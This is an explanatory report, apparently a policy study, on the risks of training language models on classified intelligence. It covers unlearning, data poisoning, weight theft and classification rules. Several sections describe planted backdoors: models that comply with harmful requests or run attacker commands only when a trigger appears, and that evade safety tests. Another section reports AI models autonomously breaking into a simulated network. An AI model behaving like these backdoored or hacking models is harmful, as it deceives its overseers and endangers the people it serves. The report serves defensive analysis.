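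A developer can claim privacy without losing quality by adding very little noise. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a model with so little noise that it performed about as well as an ordinary one, but its formal privacy guarantee was practically meaningless and the researchers could still detect memorization.

NIST warns that a vendor may claim its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published, is meant to help buyers assess such claims. An agency should ask the vendor what ε is and what counts as one record, then try to extract secrets from the finished model whatever the answers.

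### Why nobody can delete a name from the weights

Suppose the agency discovers after training that the Port Velm report should never have been in the training set. Staff can't delete the pilot's name from the weights as they could from a text file, because the weights that make the name more likely also help the model write about other pilots, other ports and other people with the same surname. Engineers can estimate which weights matter most to one answer, but setting them to zero would damage other answers, and the model might still give the name if the question were worded differently.

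Unlearning methods therefore train the model further in order to suppress the secret. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, raising the error on the material to be forgotten. Used alone, it can ruin the model. Gradient difference combines it with ordinary training on material worth keeping:

*L* = −*L*(forget) + α · *L*(keep)

Here α sets the weight given to the material worth keeping. Another method trains the model on wrong answers, for example that a customs clerk or a fisherman saw the launchers. RMU disturbs the model's activations when a question concerns the forbidden subject and is designed to leave them unchanged otherwise. UnDial trains the model to imitate its own predictions, but with the secret's tokens made less likely. Engineers can also use preference training, where they show the model pairs of answers and train it to prefer the one with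 the names blanked out.

These methods usually need examples of what the model should forget, so the engineers would have to collect the agency's most troublesome secrets in one file. That file would itself need careful protection.

### Erased or hidden?

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a strict definition of removal. If the weights after unlearning would be predictably different had the witness to the launchers been a customs clerk instead of the pilot, the weights still contain information about who the witness was.

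Researchers tested three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and wrong-answer training) by training the model on other, unrelated facts from the same collection and checking whether the forgotten facts came back. With every method, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts from pretraining, so the methods had mostly hidden those facts rather than removed them.

Results were more encouraging for facts learned through fine-tuning, in this case randomly generated birthdays. After gradient difference or wrong-answer training, the model recovered less than 35% of its accuracy, close to the 31% that a model could get right by guessing without ever seeing the birthdays. RMU did much worse. An agency's secrets would also enter the model through fine-tuning, but Deeb and Roger tested only one set of fine-tuned facts and caution that passing their test does not prove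 the facts are gone.

Later work gives less reason for confidence. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning methods on TOFU, a standard benchmark in which a model learns biographies of invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on the benchmark's measure of forgetting. Yet adversarial prompts recovered the information in 72.8% to 84.3% of tests, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. Any analyst with access to the model could attempt these attacks, because they required only the ability to ask it questions.

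*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that researchers could still read an answer from the model's internal activations after three unlearning methods had suppressed it. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, reviews evidence that forgotten information can return after engineers train the model on unrelated material or store its weights at lower precision. Both are routine ways to update a model or make it cheaper to run, so an agency could bring a secret back by accident.

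According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), further training can undo unlearning because most methods mainly change the strongest patterns in the model's activations, and those changes are easy to reverse. The paper's own method targets the weaker patterns, which most methods leave almost untouched, and it withstands further training better.

Other recent methods also improve on their predecessors. On one TOFU test, *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score for forgetting and usefulness of 0.97 for its method, 0.83 for the next best and 0.64 for a popular older one. Both leading methods did worse after further training on the forgotten material. Deeb and Roger point out that such training may teach the facts again, even to a model that had truly lost them. A model retrained without the material is therefore a useful comparison. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM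 Unlearning* (2026), the proposed method resisted relearning better than older methods but not as well as retraining.

Whether hiding a secret is enough depends on the attacker. *PrivUn* (2026) criticises standard benchmarks for considering only attackers who observe a model's answers, and not those who alter the model. An analyst on a classified network normally can't retrain the model, so hiding a secret well might be enough to protect it from her. A spy who stole the weights could retrain them at leisure to try to recover the secret.

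One of Szep and colleagues' results also looks more like hiding than removal. Before training on the hospital records, the 8-billion-weight Llama produced 83 correct names when given the first letter. After training on the records and then preference training, it produced only 3. A model that had merely forgotten the records should have guessed about as well as it did before seeing them. This one had apparently learned to avoid names, so its low score doesn't establish whether the names were still in the weights.

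### Starting again without the report

The sure ways to remove a report's influence are to retrain the model without it or to discard the adapter trained on it. These methods differ greatly in cost and in the records they require.

| Remedy | Cost | What the agency must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Discard an adapter | Seconds of work, but everything the adapter learned is lost | The adapter as a separate file, and a record of which reports went into it |
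| Retrain an adapter | Another training run, but on far fewer weights than full fine-tuning | The training set, and a way to find every report containing the secret |
| Repeat full fine-tuning | Usually more computation, and a complete new set of weights | The same, plus the weights from before fine-tuning |
| Repeat pretraining | Thousands of chips for a large model | The entire pretraining data, which normally only the developer has |

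Retraining an adapter for one of the large models the Pentagon uses would take far less compute than pretraining the model again. Pretraining even VaultGemma, which has only 1 billion weights, took 2,048 chips and 100,000 training steps. An agency would rarely need to repeat pretraining, because its own secrets would enter the model during fine-tuning.

Discarding an adapter requires the least knowledge. If the log lists the Port Velm report among the adapter's training data, staff can erase the adapter without knowing which other reports mention the pilot. To retrain it safely, they would have to find all 15 accounts of his story, because the new adapter might learn the secret from any that remained. They would also need to trace anything made from the old model, such as invented reports it generated or a second model trained on its answers. If the adapter had been merged into the base model,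 staff could no longer discard it unless the agency had kept a copy of the original weights.

Good records can also reduce the computing needed for full retraining. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on each month's reports and saves the weights at the end of the month. If the pilot's story first entered the training set in March, engineers can go back to February's weights and repeat the training from March onwards, leaving out the reports that mention him. However, the agency must guard each saved set of weights as another classified copy.

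## False material planted in the training data

A model trained on intelligence files can learn falsehoods as well as secrets, and both are security risks. Much of an agency's raw material comes from the emails and phone calls of the people it is watching, some of whom suspect they are being monitored. If the agency trains a model on their words, as Unit 8200 did with intercepted calls, they can influence the model.

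Security researchers use "poisoning" to mean planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. Poisoned data changes the model's weights, unlike instructions hidden in white text that might mislead a retrieval system, so its effect can continue after the document is deleted.

An adversary might try to teach the model a falsehood, such as that the berths at Port Velm are too shallow for warships. Or it might try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular word, phrase or other feature, called the trigger. A backdoor is hard to notice because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, as it is in most tests.

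### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to plant proportionally more. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times the standard amount for the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

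The planted documents trained the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 planted documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of planted documents, not on their share of the data.

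Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's general loss of quality grows with the share of its training data that is poisoned. A saboteur who wanted to make a model worse at everything would therefore need far more false material than one who wanted to plant a hidden response to a single phrase.

Making a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless, because an analyst would see at once that something had gone wrong. Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes in its account of the study and says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Earlier work had found some harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading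 model steal data.

The study also did not show that a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In one of the team's smaller experiments, a model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on examples of the right behaviour reduced the attack's success to almost zero.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

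Under the Pentagon's plan, engineers would start with a finished model and train it further, so the study's fine-tuning results are more relevant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to answer in German after a trigger, using sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the set contained somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to the results:

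success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, making the training set a hundred times larger raises the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs by only about five. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit the data about as well.

The researchers also planted a more worrying behaviour in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which learned to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. An ordinary safety test would have found nothing wrong, because the model still refused such requests without the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

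Some of the results help the defender. With smaller training steps, the number of poisoned examples needed to exceed 80% success with GPT-3.5 rose from 20 to 90. Further training on 100 examples of the right behaviour, in this case German questions with English answers, cut the success rate below 30%. The defender had to know what kind of misbehaviour to correct, but not what triggered it.

Ninety documents isn't many for an intelligence target, since a busy ministry with a tapped phone line could produce that many conversations in a day. But the attackers in these experiments wrote complete training examples, with both the question and the model's answer. A general on a tapped phone doesn't control what the agency does with the transcript. That makes the attack harder, though nobody has measured by how much.

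### Backdoors that survive later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous behaviour, in which the backdoor made an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

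The backdoor survived further training on clean data. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. A trigger made of rare symbols worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

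At 0.1%, though, the poison amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues didn't test the ordinary file paths with 2,500 documents, but it suggests that the gibberish study's figure of 250 is a poor guide to how many documents a complex and durable backdoor would need.

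False beliefs may fade faster. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then taught them to follow instructions. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias after this step, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' study, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. The two teams planted different things and measured them differently, so neither study is a sound basis for predicting what would happen to a model hundreds of times larger.

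### Withdrawing a false report

Intelligence services have long fed each other false information. Suppose an agency learns in June that one of its sources, a harbour pilot at Port Velm, has been working for the other side since January. Staff can look up every report from him, withdraw it and warn the people who read it, then do the same for assessments that cite those reports. They may miss some, but each false statement is in a specific document.

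Withdrawing the reports does not change the weights of a model already trained on them. An analyst who receives an answer based on the pilot's lies has no citation to check against the list of withdrawn reports. As with a secret that should never have been included, the sure remedy is to retrain the model without the material, which requires staff to know what to remove.

People who use a model may not know to look for a backdoor. Suppose a model leaves Port Velm out of its summaries whenever the text mentions a certain regiment. Everything in each summary could still be accurate. Human analysts can also overlook a port, but they can explain their reasoning, and a colleague who has read different files may disagree. If two thousand analysts use the same model, they could all get the same incomplete summary.

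A retrieval system can also repeat planted falsehoods. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) reports that three AI systems that searched for scientific data repeated a planted dataset's false conclusion, without any caveat, in about half of all runs. But the planted document is still a file, so software can help find it. When a system retrieved five documents per question, the method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) detected 88% of planted documents, with a false alarm rate of 13%. With ten documents, it detected 99%, but the false alarm rate rose to 58%. A person would have to check the results, which is at least possible when there are only ten documents to read.

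### What stands in the adversary's way

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the planted documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into a training set at all, however many they need. A classified archive makes this harder because the agency vets its sources and a foreign service can't see which files the engineers chose. The attacker also has to get a trigger to a model on a closed network.

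Vetting protects some kinds of data much better than others. Analysts scrutinise an informant's report because they intend to rely on it, but nobody can scrutinise millions of phone calls that closely. A report in an analyst's own words is also safer than a raw transcript. Graf and colleagues found that when software rewrote poisoned text, gibberish lost its effect but about two thirds of the false claims survived. An analyst's summary would probably also remove a strange phrase but keep a plausible false claim.

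An attacker who can produce enough material doesn't need to see the training set or know which pieces get into it. Graf and colleagues assumed an attacker who could only post comments on public websites and didn't know which pages a developer would use. In a simulation, they estimated that such comments could end up in 0.13% of the documents in a large web collection after filtering, about twice Wikipedia's share of a typical training set. A foreign intelligence service still couldn't test whether the poisoning had worked, because it would have no copy of the model.

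If a model reads new intercepts, an adversary can deliver the trigger by saying it on a tapped line. The adversary may not even have to do this, because analysts might type the trigger themselves. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file path that set off the backdoor was part of the user's own request. For an intelligence model, the equivalent would be the name of a ship or a town.

An insider avoids most of these obstacles. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. Someone who helps assemble a classified training set can see it, write examples in the right format and perhaps test the result. A working backdoor therefore seems more likely to come from an insider, while the people under surveillance are better placed to plant false information.

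### Recording where the data came from

Official advice concentrates on keeping records of training data. *AI Data Security*, which NSA published in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends tracking where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards, using a cryptographically signed ledger that lets people add entries but not secretly change old ones. Staff should check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and sign it when it arrives. Anyone who later revises the data should sign the change. Before each training run, engineers should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

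Under the guidance, organisations that build on another developer's model should also seek assurances about its training data. This applies to the Pentagon's plan because the companies' models were already trained on public web pages that anyone could have written.

Such a ledger would make it much harder for an insider to alter files unnoticed, but it can't show that a file's contents were true when it arrived. An authentic recording of an officer lying on the phone would pass every check. The NSA similarly explains that metadata about the origin of a photograph or video does not show whether the content is true.

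The record remains useful after a deception is discovered if it links each item to a particular informant or phone line and to every model trained on it. If the agency learns that a line has been compromised since March, engineers can list everything that came from it and retrain the affected models without those items. The agency could also limit how many items any one source contributes to a training set. The number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data, so a limit would force an adversary to control several sources.

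The guidance's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples now looks doubtful. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, published five months after the guidance, extra clean data made little difference. It can even make things worse. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 poisoned examples intended to make it answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. The model never did so. After they added 100,000 clean examples, it did so 72% of the time. Their explanation is that the clean examples, which lacked the name, taught the model to connect answering in German with the name.

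The poisoned examples were lists of numbers that contained no German, so a reviewer would have found nothing suspicious in them. An outsider would struggle to reproduce this test because a version of the same model had to write the lists, but the team found a similar effect with ordinary text. So an agency that inspects each batch of data separately, or trains a trial model on each, could approve every batch and still end up with a backdoor. It also has to test the model trained on the complete set.

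Researchers are also learning to find backdoors in finished models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a practical scanner for models whose weights are available. According to The Hacker News (2026), one sign it uses is that poisoned models tend to leak their poisoning data, so memorization can help the defender. These leaks may be rare, since *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 texts generated by a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter was related to it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary cases, but the models were very small and the method failed against some backdoors designed to evade it.

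These scanners look for triggers, so they wouldn't detect that a model had learned the wrong depth for a harbour. They also don't repair the model, and AI News points out that the main option after a warning is to discard it. An agency with good records could then search the training data for the trigger, find out who supplied it and train a replacement without that source's data.

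## Theft of the trained weights

A spy who copies a model's weights to his own computer can ask it whatever he likes, and the agency may never find out. An analyst who tries to extract a secret from the model has to use the agency's software, which can log her questions and lock her out. The spy also gets the model's abilities for a tiny fraction of what they cost to create. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

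### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, sorted them into nine groups, and found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Four of the groups are ordinary hacking: running malicious code, stealing a login, breaking the access control system, and going around it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, reaching or eavesdropping on isolated networks, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or blackmailing people. Strong protection against one group does not protect against the others, so a company with excellent software security could still lose its weights to someone with a $180 USB cable that gives full remote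 control of a computer.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access logs, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying them hard |
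| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Level 5 also requires eight independent layers of security, mathematical checks on key hardware, and extremely reliable suppliers. The model must take the same time over every calculation, so that nobody can learn anything from its timing. Protection equivalent to the government's standard for Top Secret compartmented information is only one of the requirements, so a site that meets that standard doesn't automatically reach level 5. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could achieve level 5 yet, partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist.

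The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

RAND has since extended this work from weights to the techniques that companies use to build their models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways to steal those techniques. An engineer can leave with a technique memorized or reveal it in a conference talk, so they mainly recommend dividing knowledge into compartments. The people they consulted rated recruiting staff and other human methods as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to build the model.

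There is little public evidence about how well the leading companies protect their weights in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most of them "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this is a cautious guess, not an audit result. They think the top two levels might require help from the national security community. The 2024 report counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral.

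### A terabyte or 200 megabytes

RAND treats the size of a leading model as an advantage for the defender. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours, which would give a security team time to notice.

An adapter with one ten-thousandth as many weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes and can be copied over the same connection in 16 seconds. It contains only the changes made by the military training, which a spy can't get anywhere else.

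The level 4 limit on how fast data can leave would protect the terabyte file much more than the adapter. If all 2,000 analysts read the model's answers at once, at five words a second and six bytes a word, the answers would need 480 kilobits a second. If the agency set the limit at that rate, a thief who used all of it would need 193 days to copy the terabyte file, but only 56 minutes to copy the adapter. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

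An adapter can't answer questions without its base model. If the base is an open model, the thief can download it. If it is a company's commercial model, he has to steal that too, but he can look for a copy outside the classified network, where the company may be running the same model for paying customers. Even without the base, he can learn something from the adapter. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) built software that classifies adapters and predicts how well they perform from their weights alone.

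The agency could merge the adapter into the base model, so that an outsider would have to take the whole terabyte. But an intruder who can run code on the agency's machines and has access to the original base could subtract it from the merged model, compress the difference back into an adapter and take only that. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) shows that a thief may not need the original base. Its method can recover the base's weights from several models that were fine-tuned from it with different adapters. An agency that merged a different compartment's adapter into each of several copies of the base would be creating such a set of models.

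### What a thief can learn from the weights

A thief can discard everything the agency built around the model, including the filters on its answers and the software that decides which adapters each user may activate. He can retrain the model, which sometimes brings back material that unlearning had only hidden. Even if only one question in a million brings out the harbour pilot's name, he can also ask a million or more. At RAND's estimated price, a million answers of 100 tokens each would cost less than $500.

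A thief would still have to recognise the name among a million replies. Comparing the stolen model with its base model can help, because the differences between them come from training on the classified material.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the same 10,000 pieces of web text to a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations *h* in a middle layer for each of the first five tokens, subtracted one set from the other and averaged the results:

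δ = average of (*h* after fine-tuning − *h* before)

The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet δ reflected the fine-tuning's subject. When the researchers added a multiple of δ to a fine-tuned model's activations, the model's responses drifted towards that subject whatever they asked. One model that had learned false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with a method for baking a cake.

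The team then gave such results to an AI system and let it send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. A system that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first system also did well on specific details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered more detail by comparing the two models' predictions for each token. In their default setting, the method favours tokens with a high value of

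*p*(fine-tuned)² / *p*(base)

Suppose a model has been fine-tuned on the Port Velm report. After the words "the crew unloaded the", it gives "cargo" a probability of 0.2 and "launchers" 0.05. The base model also gives "cargo" 0.2, but it gives "launchers" only 0.001. The scores are 0.2 for "cargo" and 2.5 for "launchers", so the method will usually choose "launchers", even though the fine-tuned model would more often write "cargo".

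The researchers generated each text from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", so an attacker would not need to know what the training was about. In 16 of 20 tests, they recovered at least two specific details that the training had planted, such as the name of a drug or the number of votes in a ballot. The method can work without the weights if the attacker has the full output probabilities of both models. An agency can hide these probabilities from its users, but someone who steals the weights can calculate them.

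The method also revealed a name that nobody had meant to plant. The AI system that wrote the training documents had repeatedly used a fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez, and her name appeared in the output for every model and subject tested. In a real archive, the equivalent might be an officer whose name is at the bottom of hundreds of reports.

These experiments probably overstate what a thief could learn from a model trained on a large and varied archive. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated web text into the training data, their system could on average identify no more than the broad subject. Fine-tuning on a broad range of conversations left little or no trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. How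 easily researchers could detect a quirk from a model's internals depended heavily on how the model had been trained, and more realistic training often made detection harder.

An adapter trained only on TALLOW's reports, however, would be about as narrow as fine-tuning gets. Keeping that training in its own adapter prevents colleagues without access from asking about it, but also makes a stolen copy easier to interpret. The agency could mix unrelated text into the training, although in one of Minder and colleagues' three models this also weakened what the model learned. Revealing even the broad subject could do harm, because if Port Velm's security service discovered that the Americans had a compartment about missiles in its harbour, it would start watching everyone who works there.

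Other methods could help a spy who has stolen a broader model. *WARP* (2026) uses a model's weights to estimate the mix of subjects in its training data, and worked on a small version of GPT-2 trained on news articles. If the method also worked on a much larger model, a spy might learn how much of the archive concerned each country. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model answer direct questions about what it was trained on. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses weights to find public documents similar to the training data, a method that would be less useful where the only similar documents are secret.

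### Insiders and partners

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought this limit unnecessary or impossible. Part of the answer is to let people use a model without letting them copy it. For example, two thousand analysts could question a model through an interface that returns only text, while perhaps twenty administrators and engineers could access the weights file.

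Under the Pentagon's plan, those twenty might include cleared staff from the AI company. An engineer who runs the training knows where the weights are, how to make them smaller and which large transfers look normal. Foreign governments have good reason to approach such people, because they could help obtain both a company's technology and a military's secrets. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, whom it accused of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

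The agency can require several people to approve any copying of the weights, which RAND includes at level 3. It can also use confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted even while processing it, so that an administrator who controls the machine can't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for routine use with large models.

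Partnerships with companies also create risks outside the classified building. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz, argues that as the nuclear laboratories become harder to penetrate, attackers have more reason to go after their partners. Each company or cloud service that shares data with a laboratory gives attackers another possible way in, and some are much less secure than others. Wentz notes that OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems by intruders looking for details of its model designs.

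An intruder at the company wouldn't find the military adapter if the department had kept it on its own network. He might find the base model that the adapter needs, or the training code, which he could alter before engineers take it into the secure site. Wentz also worries that if hackers looking for commercial secrets appeared to be probing nuclear weapons systems, the United States might retaliate more severely than for ordinary industrial espionage. That risk could deter some hackers.

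### Copying a model through its answers

A thief can also imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model on them. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies in an advisory of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and accused them of using billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and went through cloud providers, resellers and proxies to avoid detection.

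These routes don't exist on a closed military network, which has no public accounts or resellers and where administrators know who every user is. An analyst who secretly wrote down 2,000 tokens of answers a day would need more than 1,300 years to collect a billion tokens. If she automated the questions, the unusual traffic might expose her, and she would still have to smuggle out about four gigabytes of text, twenty times the size of the adapter.

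Distillation is also a poor way to steal facts. It mainly transfers skills and needs a huge number of examples to do so, while a spy who wants the pilot's name needs only one correct answer. A distilled copy of the commercial model wouldn't help someone who had stolen the military adapter, because the adapter works only with the original weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubts that the abilities of distilled models will hold up over time, according to Axios.

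### Attackers with better tools

RAND's levels assume that difficult attacks require money and rare skills, an assumption that AI is making less true. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

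The models had some advantages. Testers had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A defended government network would be harder to break into. But security measures that kept criminals out in 2024 may not do so in 2027, so agencies shouldn't assume that a site stays at the level it once reached. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses first, but they need staff to fix them.

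Disconnecting a classified network from the internet protects it from models attacking over the internet, but not from a model already running on it. An insider who lacked the skill to break into the system that stores the weights might ask that model for help. The military wants its models to refuse few requests, so it would need to make sure they still refuse this one.

### What a disconnected site already prevents

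Accredited sites without an internet connection already prevent many kinds of theft. RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Companies have to accept that risk because their customers expect to reach the model online at any hour, but a classified site has no such customers. It also has guards, cleared staff and bans on personal devices, which are among the protections a company would find hardest to add.

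Breaking into an isolated network is also easier than getting a large file out of it. Saboteurs damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges with malicious software even though the control computers were not connected to the internet, but the software didn't have to send anything back. A thief would have to get the weights out of the network too, which means moving a terabyte, or at least 200 megabytes.

However, isolation has failed to protect American secrets before. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, and cites the CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks obtained. Wentz warns that the nuclear laboratories' disconnected systems are also "not immune". AI training may also create new weaknesses, since it requires large amounts of unfamiliar software and frequent deliveries of new models from outside.

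A thief who got in might prefer the original documents to the model. TALLOW's 5,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each would take up about 20 megabytes as plain text, a tenth the size of the adapter. Stealing the weights makes more sense when the archive is too large to carry. At ten bytes a word, Unit 8200's reported 100 billion words of Arabic would take up a terabyte. An adapter trained on them would hold only a small part of that information, but it would fit on any memory card.

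Stealing the weights also makes sense when they are less well protected than the documents. An agency might send a model trained on its agents' reports to every office that could use a better assistant, though it wouldn't normally share the reports that widely. The drone models that leave Ukraine's platform by agreement end up in enemy territory. An agency could create a similar risk by putting a small model on laptops that soldiers take on patrol, even if they wouldn't normally be allowed to carry the secret reports it was trained on.

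## What US classification rules say about a trained model

Whether an agency may put a trained model on a soldier's laptop depends partly on how it classifies the weights. The main American rules date from 2009 and 2010 and were written with documents, photographs and databases in mind. They have no provision for model weights, so an agency has to work out how each rule applies.

### The March 2026 notice

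The most direct official guidance is ISOO's notice on AI, issued on 30 March 2026. It covers both classified information and controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but which agencies must still protect. Its only outright prohibition is on entering either kind of information into an unaccredited system, or into any system with internet access or connections outside the agency's control. Otherwise, ISOO mostly tells agencies to apply the existing rules to AI.

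It also advises an agency to find out what kind of AI system it has before allowing secrets on the system. The agency should consult its chief information officer, security and IT staff, and the people who manage classification, then update its policies.

Besides the open and closed systems described earlier, the notice defines an "asymmetric" kind, which takes in outside material such as web pages but doesn't pass on what users type. This distinction helps an agency keep users' secrets from escaping through the software, but it doesn't help much with secrets already in the weights. If engineers trained a model on classified reports in an accredited data centre and then stopped updating it, it would be a closed system, and staff there could use it without breaking the prohibition. The notice has no rule about what label the model should carry or which of those staff may query it.

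### Is a trained model a new classified document?

The nearest existing rule is derivative classification, under which new material drawn from classified sources carries their classification. *Executive Order 13526* applies it to people who "reproduce, extract, or summarize" classified information. The contractor rules in the eCFR's *Classification* apply it to staff who "incorporate, paraphrase, restate, or generate in new form" such information. Training seems closest to generating information in new form, at least when the model has memorized some of its training data.

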